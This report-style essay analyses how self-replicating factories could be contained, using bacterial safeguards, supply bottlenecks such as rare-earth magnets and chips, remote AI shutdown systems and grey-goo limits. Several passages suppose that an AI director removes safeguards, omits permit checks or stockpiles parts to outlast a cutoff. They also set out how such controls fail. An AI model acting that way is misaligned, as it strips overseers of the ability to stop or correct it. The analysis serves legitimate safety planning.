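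Even an undetectable escape rate can matter in a large population. A 1,000-litre tank with a billion cells per millilitre holds a million billion cells. If the bipA strain escaped at exactly the detection limit, the tank would contain about 2,200 escapees.

A test in more natural conditions gave little evidence of how well the dependence itself contains the bacteria. Durán-Viseras, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains*, added a bipA-dependent strain to jars of river water. Its share of the microbes fell from about 30% to 0.1% or less in four days. The team found no sign of escape or of the strain's genes passing to other bacteria, although it could have missed a transfer affecting fewer than about 75 cells per millilitre. In a second experiment, a closely related strain that did not need bipA declined at much the same rate, so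 the bacteria seem to have disappeared mainly because they competed badly with the wild ones.

The comparison with factories is most useful for accidents. It shows that making a replicator depend on something absent from its surroundings can contain it very well, that several dependencies can work better than one, and that failures may come from parts nobody thought of as safeguards. There would also be far fewer factories than bacteria. At the bipA strain's detection limit, a million factories would have about a two in a million chance of producing even one escapee. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the escape rate for machines.

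The comparison with bacteria fails when somebody wants to remove the safeguard, because bacteria escape through random mutation, whereas an engineer can look for a substitute and test it. But *Safety by design* explains that when a safeguard slows growth, cells that lose it have an advantage. Similarly, owners who dropped an expensive safeguard could expand faster than those who kept it.

### A fault, a saboteur and an AI director

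The table compares how the safeguards would perform against a malfunctioning machine, a person who wants to remove them, and an AI system that directs the factory and can redesign its machines.

| Safeguard | Malfunction | Person removing it | AI director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast control | Strong | Works if others control the plan and the transmitter | Fails if the AI sends the signal |
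| Artificial vitamin or fuel | Strong | Works if others control the supply | Works until the AI can make or replace it |
| Encrypted blueprint | Strong against errors in the file | Fails if the person has the key | Fails if the AI has the key |
| Time or generation limit | Strong if a broken counter stops copying | Weak if it exists only in software | Weak if it exists only in software |
| Audit trail | Helps to trace faulty copies | Needs independent records | Needs records the AI cannot alter |
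| Products that cannot replicate | Strong | Fails if the person can change what the factory makes | Fails if the AI can change what the factory makes |

A malfunctioning machine has no aim, so it is unlikely to overcome several unrelated safeguards by chance. Built-in containment works best against malfunctions, as long as a failure stops the machine. A shared software fault could still defeat the same safeguard in every copy at once.

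A person who wants to remove a safeguard may own the factory and have the legal right to modify it. Safeguards inside the machine then offer little protection, because the owner can build the next copy without them. An outside supplier or key holder can still refuse to cooperate, so it helps to divide control among people with different interests.

An AI director could redesign machines far faster than a person could, and would do so as part of its normal work. It might remove a safeguard without any hostile intent. If told to cut costs, for example, it might replace an expensive imported part with a local one, ending the dependence on imports that people were counting on for containment. People could forbid changes to certain parts and inspect each new design, but they would have to understand the design well enough to see which parts mattered. A change elsewhere could undo a safeguard that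 still looked intact, as happened in the bacteria.

### Who sends the signal

Freitas and Merkle think the safety of the broadcast architecture is particularly clear when the central computer is large and "under our direct control". The architecture ensures that the machines follow the transmitter's instructions, but people could still lose control of the transmitter. Feynman's Autofacs, for instance, would take most of their direction from AI in a data centre. If that AI pursued its own aims, or those of somebody who had taken it over, so would every Autofac that received its signals.

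A broadcast system also concentrates power. Someone who wanted to misuse 10,000 independent factories would have to gain control of each one, but if a single transmitter directs them all, gaining control of the transmitter would be enough. The same concentration lets honest operators stop all the factories at once.

People could keep some control by requiring the machines to have a permit to copy themselves, issued by a human organisation separate from the AI system that sends their detailed commands. Each permit might be valid for ten copies or one month. People could then decide how many factories they wanted without checking billions of commands, which nobody could do by hand. If they did nothing, the permits would run out and copying would stop.

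Broadcast control works only if the machines cannot copy themselves without a permit, and an AI system that designs their controllers could leave out the permit check. The organisation would therefore need control over something the AI could not redesign or make, such as the chips that perform the check. The protection would last only while the factories had to get those chips from someone else.

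## Physical bottlenecks as control points

A control point is an input or step that replication cannot do without and that someone outside can watch, ration or cut off. A chip that checks copying permits would be a control point that engineers built in on purpose. Industry also has bottlenecks that nobody planned as safeguards, and people might use some of them to slow or stop AI-directed factories. A good control point passes six tests:

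- replication needs it, so factories without it stop copying or copy much more slowly;
- few suppliers make it, so a handful of companies or governments can withhold it;
- its use is visible, so outsiders can tell who receives it and how much;
- substitutes are slow, taking years to develop and produce;
- stockpiles are short, because the input is bulky, perishable or impossible to store;
- restricting it does tolerable harm to everyone else who uses it.

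The table applies these tests to a robot industry on Earth that still buys some of its parts. The ratings are rough judgements, and "yes" always means the candidate does well as a control point.

| Candidate | Needed | Few suppliers | Visible | Slow substitutes | Short stockpiles | Tolerable harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips and lithography machines | Yes, for the AI | Yes | Machines yes, chips partly | Yes | No | No |
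| Data centres that run the AI | Yes, unless it runs on site | Partly | Yes, if large | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rare-earth magnets | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Precision gears and screws | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Machine tools | Yes | Only the most precise | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Electricity | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | At a single site |
| Ore or land | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | At a single site |

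No candidate control point meets all six criteria. Chips and magnets have the fewest suppliers, but they are small, durable and valuable for their weight, which makes them easy to hoard and smuggle. Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, but anyone with enough solar panels can generate it.

### Rare-earth magnets

China's export controls on rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals, are the closest thing so far to a real test of a control point for robots. The strongest magnets in wide use combine the rare earth neodymium with iron and boron, often with a little of two others, dysprosium and terbium. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets.

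On 4 April 2025, China introduced export controls on seven heavy rare earths and on related compounds, metals and magnets, according to the IEA. Less than three weeks later, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the "magnet issue" had affected production of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus. Bloomberg's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that weeks of delay were likely while exporters dealt with the stricter permit rules. Fortune explains that Optimus needs these magnets for its arm motors, which have to be small without overheating or breaking, whereas Tesla's cars mostly do without them. Reuters' *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs* (2025) reported that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military uses, and that Tesla was trying to get a licence.

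Musk's remarks show that a magnet shortage can delay a robot maker, but not by how much, since Tesla was still making Optimus in small numbers. The evidence from carmakers is better. China's exports of these materials fell sharply in April and May, and some car plants cut production or shut temporarily.

China eased the shortage by granting licences, and exports recovered over the following months. Other remedies would have taken much longer. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to use less of them and eventually cut its total demand by 30%. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, even with planned expansions, to meet less than a fifth of magnet demand outside China in 2035. New plants need specialised equipment that can take several years to arrive. For one process that improves the magnets' performance, the IEA found only one equipment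 supplier outside China, whose machines reportedly cost over ten times as much as Chinese ones.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths, processing equipment, and foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths. In November, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, it suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force, according to the Global Rift blog post *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

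China has also learned to restrict exports to some countries more than others. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, with most countries supplied freely but sales restricted to the United States and, since January, to Japan. American buyers received 512 tons of magnets in August 2026, 13% less than a year before, according to *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (MiningMX, 2026).

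Even that reduced supply would be plenty for robots. If a humanoid contains 3 kg of these magnets, the August shipment would be enough for about 170,000 humanoids. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant, which can build 10,000 a year, would need only 30 tons annually. A limit on total tonnage would hurt carmakers long before it constrained a small robot industry. To slow robot production, the supplier would have to refuse particular buyers and stop them from getting magnets from resellers or old motors.

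High rare-earth prices would not do much to limit robot production either. Dysprosium and terbium now cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. But rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. Robot buyers could probably accept a larger increase, because the work robots do is so valuable. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Adding $3,000 to its price for magnets would extend that by four days.

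The greatest weakness of magnets as a control point is that restricting them would harm everyone else who needs them. The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 controls, if fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. A government would hesitate to do that much damage to stop one group of factories unless it already considered them a grave danger.

### Advanced chips and lithography machines

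The controllers in robots and machine tools can use older chips, which plants in many countries make, but the AI that directs a large industry needs many advanced processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these processors, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024, and customers typically wait a year or more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that new chip plants take years to build, and predicts that chip production will be the last part of AI development that AI automates, because the work involves so many different physical tasks.

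The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, after the chip designer Nvidia produced chips that fell just below the limits. The Netherlands has withheld licences for EUV lithography machines bound for China since 2019 and has required licences for some older types since 2023. The US government relaxed its policy in December 2025, when it said it would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

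Export controls on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines have been easier to enforce than controls on chips. An EUV machine fills dozens of freight containers and needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it, whereas a processor fits in a suitcase. Buyers have evaded the chip controls by using front companies and shipping through third countries. Others have rented computing power in foreign data centres, which was often legal.

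Export controls have only slowed Chinese chipmakers. In 2023 the Chinese company SMIC was producing fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, many of which it had bought before the restrictions. By 2025 a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet made working chips. How long an export ban protects a lead depends on how hard the other side works to close it.

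Better software would also weaken a limit on chips. If a government froze the number of chips available to an AI-directed industry, but the AI became twice as efficient every year, the same chips could direct twice as many factories each year, and the industry could keep doubling annually without new chips. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient, or about 40 doublings, before it reached physical limits. A limit on chips would therefore have to be combined with limits on the software that runs on them or on the robots it directs.

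### Machine tools, gears and screws

Machine tools are needed to make almost every manufactured part, including parts for more machine tools. China makes roughly a third of the world's supply by value, while Japan and Germany are particularly strong in the most precise types. Forty-two countries coordinate export controls on these tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. Its lists specify which tools to control based on their accuracy and how many directions they can move in at once. The members include Russia, one of the countries the others most want to restrict, but not China.

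Exporters and buyers have evaded machine-tool controls for decades. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for making submarine propellers, using export papers that described simpler equipment. Other governments did not find out until years later. After Western countries banned machine-tool sales to Russia in 2022, Russian factories bought tools through intermediaries in third countries and turned to Chinese makers.

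Some manufacturers fit their machine tools with a sensor that detects relocation and locks the controls until the manufacturer unlocks them. This makes it harder to resell a machine secretly, but it does not reveal what the machine is making. An owner who wanted to copy factories could leave the machine where it was and use it to make parts for new machine tools. A good milling machine can last for decades, so a ban on new ones would do little to stop an owner who already had a full workshop.

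Cutting and grinding tools wear out much sooner. In 2024 China generally banned exports to the United States of certain superhard materials, a class that includes synthetic diamond. It later suspended the ban and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but it still forbids sales to American military users. A lasting cutoff would affect existing machine shops as well as new ones, although they could often switch to other abrasives and work more slowly.

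Precision gears and screws convert the fast spin of a motor into slow, accurate movement. The Japanese companies Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated the market for gears in robot joints, but Chinese makers have taken a growing share. Governments have paid less attention to these parts than to chips. A gear is hard to trace once it is inside a joint, and a factory with good grinding machines might learn to make its own.

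On 30 November 2026, China announced that it would require export licences for certain legged robots, their complete joints and related software from 29 December. A joint made for a controlled robot needs a licence if it exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). A 3 kg joint with 250 newton-metres of torque would not need one, because it has only 83 newton-metres per kilogram.

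The hardware rules mostly leave out two-legged robots, so a foreign factory could still import Chinese humanoids freely. The broader software rules apply to every type of legged robot and cover operating systems, simulation tools, systems for training AI models, and know-how for groups of robots that work together. Exporters also have to declare the specifications of robots that come close to the thresholds, which gives Chinese customs officials a record of sales that need no licence. China says its concern is military use and promises to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The rules could make robot exports more visible, but they were not designed to limit replication.

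Robot builders might also get scarce machinery by paying more for it. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machine tools and construction workers once robots can do all physical work. An ordinary shortage would then affect other industries first, but an export ban could target robot factories specifically.

### Data centres that run the AI

If an AI model in a distant data centre directs a factory, whoever runs the data centre can stop the instructions almost at once. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* reported that the system the company uses for its research can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

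A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model checks the working model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. The arrangement therefore shares the main advantage of a copying permit, which is that a failure stops the work.

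A 35-second delay is negligible for factories. Even if their number doubled every week, it would grow by only about 0.004% in that time. People would take far longer to notice the problem and decide to act.

A more serious limitation is that the permission check covers only models running on OpenAI's own research computers. Models that OpenAI offers to the public run on a different system, where the company says it has other ways to withdraw them. Anyone who ran a stolen model elsewhere could leave out the check. OpenAI also cannot stop other companies' models, or models that anyone can download and run. A factory whose directing AI lost access to one data centre might switch to another model within minutes if its owner had prepared a replacement.

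Governments can order companies to withdraw a model, which extends this control beyond a single firm. Binder mentions that in 2026 the US government temporarily placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 under export control days after its release. But such orders also work best on a model that only its developer can run.

Stopping the AI may not stop the machines. A robot with its own controller might finish its current task, and a conveyor might keep running until someone switched it off. A sudden halt can also be dangerous, for example if it leaves molten metal in a furnace with nothing controlling the temperature. Designers would need to give each machine a safe shutdown routine that could run without the AI but could not start building another copy.

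Large data centres are easy to find because they draw as much power as a town and need substations and cooling equipment. A small one inside a factory would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial computing. If AI becomes efficient enough to run a factory from a few racks of computers, remote shutdown will no longer be a dependable control.

### Electricity, ore and land

A utility can disconnect a factory from the grid in seconds. This stops nearly all the factory's machines, and harms few other people if only that site loses power. Cutting electricity is the best candidate for stopping a known factory that depends on the grid, but not one with its own solar panels, gas turbines or batteries.

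Building new power supplies takes time. In 2025, buyers of large transformers commonly waited two to four years. Solar panels are quicker to install, but China makes more than 80% of them. These limits would slow a large industry much more than a seed factory, which could start with power that another business no longer used.

Mining has many suppliers, so outsiders would find it hard to deny a factory iron or aluminium ore. Refining is more concentrated. The IEA puts China's share of the world's copper-smelting capacity at 50% in 2025, up from about 15% in 2005. Some ordinary chemicals can also become bottlenecks. Fighting in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, disrupting a route that carries half of the world's seaborne sulphur. Refiners of copper, nickel and rare earths need sulphuric acid, and China curbed its own exports of the acid in May. The disruption raised costs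 in several industries at once, so restricting sulphur to restrain one industry would also harm others.

A government can use its control of land to refuse permission to build, inspect a site or seize it, and satellites can detect a large factory as soon as its foundations are laid. This requires no special knowledge of the machines inside. But a government controls land only within its own territory, and Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, construction would move to a neighboring state.

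### How long a stockpile would last

Factories with a stock of a restricted part can keep copying for a while after a cutoff. Suppose the stock is *S* tons and the industry at first uses *c* tons a year. If its use doubles every *T* years, the rate after *t* years is *c* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The total amount it has used by then is:

*total use* = *cT* ÷ ln 2 × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1)

The stock runs out when this total equals *S*, which gives:

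*t* = *T* × log₂(1 + *S* ln 2 ÷ (*cT*))

A stock that would last ten years at the initial rate of use (*S* ÷ *c* = 10) lasts log₂(1 + 6.93) years, or about three, if use doubles every year.

| Stock, in years of initial use | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 months | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 4.3 years | 3 years | 7 months |
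| 100 | 10.3 years | 6.1 years | 11 months |

Faster growth uses up the stock sooner, but it also allows more copying before the stock runs out. With ten years' supply, an industry that doubles yearly grows about eightfold, while one that doubles every five weeks grows more than seventyfold. The short time in the last column therefore shouldn't reassure people trying to prevent that growth.

A new industry can also stockpile a large supply relative to its needs, because it needs so little at first. In the earlier example, a plant making 10,000 humanoids a year uses 30 tons of magnets, so ten years' supply is 300 tons. American buyers received more than that from China in August 2026 alone, even though supply was reduced that month. The IEA estimates that all countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their vulnerable rare-earth and magnet imports at a net operating cost of around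 $200 million. It recommends such reserves for good economic reasons, but they would also weaken magnets as a control point if robot makers could draw on them.

The formula assumes that the industry keeps growing at full speed until its stock of parts runs out. An AI director that expected a cutoff might stop expanding and save the stock for repairs. A stock that would last ten years at the initial rate of use could then keep the original machines going for much longer, because replacing worn parts takes less material than building new machines.

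### Slowing growth and stopping machines

Cutting off electricity or the controlling AI can stop existing machines, as withholding an artificial fuel would. A ban on new chips, magnets, gears or machine tools mainly prevents more copies, so machines already making weapons or damaging their surroundings can continue until their parts wear out.

Wear stops a fast-growing group of machines later than a group of steady size, because most of the machines in the growing group are new. Suppose every robot contains a part that lasts exactly five years and that nobody can replace once supply is cut off. If owners have bought the same number of robots each year, a fifth of the robots stop in the first year after the cutoff. If the number of robots has been doubling every year, only about 3% stop in that year, because the rest were less than four years old at the cutoff.

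| Years after the cutoff | Share stopped, same number built each year | Share stopped, number had doubled yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | 80% | 48% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Owners could keep robots running longer by taking good parts from broken ones. Consumables such as cutting tools, lubricants and process gases would run out sooner than motors or chips, often within months. Withholding them is useful for stopping production, but they are easier to replace with lower-quality substitutes.

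Limiting supplies and disconnecting factories can support each other. A limit on new chips or magnets keeps the number of factories small enough for people to find and disconnect them. Disconnection then stops particular factories without a global ban that would also close car plants. Neither control works well if the first sign of trouble comes after the factories have their own power and on-site AI.

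### Who would hold the control

Control over these inputs is divided among many governments and companies. China has the most control over magnets. Forethought names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States as countries in the semiconductor supply chain. Private companies can switch off their own AI models, and utilities can disconnect local factories. No single government or company can restrict every input, which protects against abuse but makes a coordinated cutoff slow to arrange.

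Other countries cannot cut a country off from inputs it makes itself. China's control over the supply of magnets could restrain factories in China only if the Chinese government chose to use it. Forethought thinks an expansion based on physical industry may favour countries like China and the Gulf states, because of their industrial strength and looser regulation. The country with the most control over magnets could therefore also have the most self-replicating factories.

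Governments already use these controls for other purposes. In July 2026 China threatened to retaliate against a US ban on Chinese robot imports, with rare earths as possible leverage (Stan, 2026, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*). The pauses in its rare-earth controls are also part of trade negotiations with Washington. A government that gives up a restriction in exchange for lower tariffs cannot rely on having it later as a safeguard, and imposing restrictions too often encourages customers to find other suppliers.

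Rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025 because of new refineries in the United States and higher production in Malaysia, according to the IEA. The agency estimates that supplying the rest of the world with magnets without China would take about $60 billion of investment over a decade, which is little compared with the value of the production at risk. Governments therefore have strong economic security reasons to remove this bottleneck, even if nobody intends to build a self-replicating factory.

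A supplier of chips or gears loses money when it refuses a customer, and may not know what that customer is building. A safety agreement would have to compensate suppliers or require all of them to refuse together. It would also need rules for restoring supply, since anyone who could stop other people's industry without explanation would have dangerous power.

### Whether AI-run industry would remove the bottleneck

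Cost alone could lead an AI director to replace restricted imports with local parts. The AI could redesign motors to use weaker magnets and help fill gaps in knowledge. The IEA lists several such gaps outside China, including data on how to separate rare earths and practical experience of making magnets to industrial standards. Filling them would still take physical experiments and new equipment.

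The stockpile formula shows how much of a part the industry would need while it developed its own supply. If a replacement takes *L* years and the industry wants to keep growing in the meantime, it needs:

*S* = *cT* ÷ ln 2 × (2^(*L*/*T*) − 1)

If use of an input doubles every year, covering a three-year wait for a replacement requires a stock equal to about ten years of use at the initial rate. A five-year wait requires about 45 years' worth, and a ten-year wait nearly 1,500. An input that takes a decade to replace, as advanced lithography might, therefore limits growth far more than one that takes three years. If AI cut the replacement time from ten years to five, the required stock would fall by a factor of 33.

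The industry could stockpile magnets more easily while it was small. The plant that uses 30 tons of magnets a year would need about 1,340 tons to cover five years of growth, which is less than three months of China's magnet exports to the United States at the August 2026 rate. An industry a thousand times larger would need 1.3 million tons, which no buyer could collect unnoticed. People would therefore have to record purchases of critical parts and limit unusually large stocks while the industry was still small and its orders looked like any other buyer's.

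## Uncontained replication in the natural environment

Every control point in the last section is something a factory has to buy, mine or plug into. A machine that could copy itself from soil, plants and sunlight would need no suppliers. The best-known fear of this kind is "grey goo", in which tiny self-replicating machines turn much of the living world into more of themselves. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

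- someone can build machines that copy themselves from common natural materials;
- the machines need no imported part and no signal from outside;
- they outgrow the living things they compete with;
- nobody detects and stops them in time.

All four have to be true of the same machine.

### Dyson's and Drexler's warnings

In a 1972 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He warned that the technology, if used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". But he assumed that the programs would always stay under human control, so he was worried about what people would tell the machines to do rather than about machines escaping.

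Drexler described a danger on a much smaller scale in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). His assemblers would be molecular machines that build things by moving reactive molecules into place. If an assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, 36 doublings in ten hours would produce 68 billion assemblers. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if their chemicals did not run out long before then. The assembler in this example floats in a bottle of prepared chemicals, so it could not live in the wild. Drexler also warned of replicators that could live in the wild, including artificial plants that crowd out real ones and omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He stressed that such machines need not be superior to life in any way that people would value.

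### Freitas's limits

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought these fears to a wide audience with an essay in *Wired*. Freitas (2000) replied with the first quantitative study of the danger, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He assumed robots made mostly of carbon. Ordinary rock contains about 0.03% carbon and very little usable energy, whereas living matter is about 23% carbon and also serves as fuel. The Earth's roughly 5 trillion tons of living matter contain enough carbon for about 1.2 trillion tons of robots.

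The smallest self-replicating robot that Robert Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and two arms, each of which places a million molecules a second. He estimated that it would take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, one robot and its copies would use up all the carbon in living things in about 109 doublings, or three hours.

Other limits would slow the process. Robots drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to reach the whole globe from one place. A million evenly spaced release sites would cut this to about 40 minutes, but only a planned attack would have so many. Some elements would also be scarce. Published designs for such machinery contain up to 8% sulphur, compared with 0.2% in the human body, so waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. The lunar factory has a similar shortage of hydrogen, and in both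 cases designers might get around the problem by choosing other materials.

Freitas considered waste heat the most restrictive limit. He assumed that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by becoming warmer. If the last doubling releases heat *E*, the shortest time it can take without exceeding a temperature *T* is:

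*t* = *E* ÷ (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *P*)

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* is how well its surface radiates heat, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and *P* is the heat from sunlight. With 4°C of warming, the Earth radiates an extra 10,000 trillion watts, about 500 times humanity's present energy use. Freitas calculated that the process would take about 20 months at this level of warming. Faster robots would be hotter and easier to detect. If they finished the last doubling in less than about 12 days, they would boil the water in the living things they were consuming.

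The 20-month figure is too long on Freitas's own assumptions because it includes 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. Only 23% of that mass could become robots, and the last doubling would make only half of them, so it would take about two months. Freitas estimated that the period limited by heat lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, which would give people around four months. The result also assumes wasteful chemistry. Drexler thought the waste could in theory fall to 0.1 MJ per kilogram, which would allow a last doubling of about 1,000 seconds without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design close to this, and noted that living things use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

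He also considered robots that would not start by eating living things.

| Scenario | Raw material and energy | Speed | Earliest warning Freitas calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey plankton | Methane and carbon dioxide in the sea | Copying time of 1,000 seconds assumed | Warmer water at the seabed, at about 20,000 tons of robots |
| Grey dust | Carbon dioxide in the air, and sunlight | Two days to block out the sun | Dust monitors, or a 1% dimming of sunlight |
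| Grey lichen | Rock and sunlight | 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things | Regular sampling of soil and rock |

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect all these scenarios early, but this is doubtful for grey dust. Sunlight would dim by 1% only three and a half hours before the dust blocked it completely. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors could detect the robots at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but that would give only about 14 hours' warning. However, his two-day figure ignores the time the dust takes to spread. The wind would need weeks to carry robots from a single release around the world.

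Freitas's defences would also require technology as advanced as the threat. To remove the dust, a million sites, about one per town, would each launch 88 kg of tiny robots carrying nets. Checking every cell on Earth except bacteria once a year would take about a billion trillion robots, which together would fill only 1,000 cubic metres. According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy replied that a shield of this kind seemed "outlandishly dangerous" in itself. Freitas also made less exotic proposals, including satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously for unexplained heat and an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological replicators that forage for themselves.

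### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought molecular manufacturing needed anything like the replicators he had warned about. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. Its machines would stay in fixed positions, conveyors would move parts between them, and someone would supply the chemicals and power. The factory could make another factory, but its tiny arms would do nothing if removed. Such machines would not need to move around, feed on natural resources or evolve.

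Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a runaway replicator on purpose, though with "great difficulty and little incentive". They were more concerned about weapons made in molecular factories, which would be easier to build and attract more money. They still wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. By their argument, the main commercial reason to build grey goo disappears, but Freitas and Merkle point out that somebody may still build a machine that is inefficient and unnecessary.

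British scientists were also sceptical. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported on a workshop where many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), which the Royal Society wrote with the Royal Academy of Engineering, concluded that such machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. It gave priority to research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which companies were already making. That priority was reasonable in 2004, but it did not settle whether anyone could ever build self-replicating nanorobots.

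### Whether molecular assemblers are possible

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces letters in which Drexler debated this with Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Smalley had earlier objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction, as in ordinary chemistry.

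Smalley's stronger objection was that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He thought that reliable control would require something like an enzyme, which needs a liquid to work in. All known enzymes work in water, and machines that depend on water could not make silicon crystals or steel. Drexler replied that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules, their positions or the target. Smalley doubted that the reactions that worked would ever amount to more than "a very, very short list".

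In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in 2004, the physicist Richard Jones wrote that he didn't think Drexler's machines would break any physical law, but he considered them the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology. At ordinary temperatures, the random motion of molecules would constantly shake the parts, and surfaces would tend to stick together. Living cells use both effects to assemble themselves, whereas rigid gears have to overcome them. Jones also doubted that engineers could make something better adapted to the Earth than life is, and thought it unrealistic for at least 20 years. Nobody has done it in the 20 years since.

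Experiments have now tested part of the dispute. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, including Freitas and Merkle, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon chip (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Their microscope holds the chip above a surface dotted with upright molecules, each carrying a carbon pair under a protective iodine atom. The operators remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the carbon pair with a prepared site on the chip, push the two together with the voltage off, and pull them apart. If the carbon's bond to its molecule breaks before its bond to the chip, the carbon stays on the chip. Each molecule delivers one pair, so the operators move to a fresh molecule for the next.

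The team placed a single pair where it intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The hardest step, lengthening the second of two neighbouring carbon chains, worked in 27 of 32 attempts. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 atoms.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues at the same company used the same molecule on bare silicon without prepared sites. The molecule delivered its carbon in only 54% of attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team then made a version with shorter legs and carbon in place of a germanium atom. This version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

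These results support Drexler on the basic chemistry. Mechanical positioning can make and break chosen bonds without enzymes or water, and when a reaction went wrong, better preparation or a different molecule fixed it. But the list of reactions is still very short, as Smalley expected. The work took place in a vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where the shaking that worried Jones is slight.

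An assembler is still a long way off. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of placing nine pairs in a row without an error is about 52%. Freitas's smallest robot would take 35 million such steps. Even with one error in ten million steps, only about 3% of the robots would be faultless. Open Philanthropy does not count scanning tunnelling microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because people cannot program them to make objects large enough to see. AI could design new molecular tools quickly, but someone would still have to test each one on an instrument.

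### Three possible replicators

The table applies the four premises to an ordinary-sized factory, a hypothetical assembler that operates in the wild, and mirror bacteria, which are proposed organisms built from mirror images of life's molecules.

| Premise | Factory that needs steel and chips | Free-living assembler | Mirror bacteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can build it to use natural materials | No | Nobody knows how | Not yet, but probably possible |
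| It needs no imports or signals | No | Only if someone designs it that way | Yes, unless someone adds a dependence |
| It outgrows living competitors | No | Unknown | Possibly, because few natural enemies could attack it |
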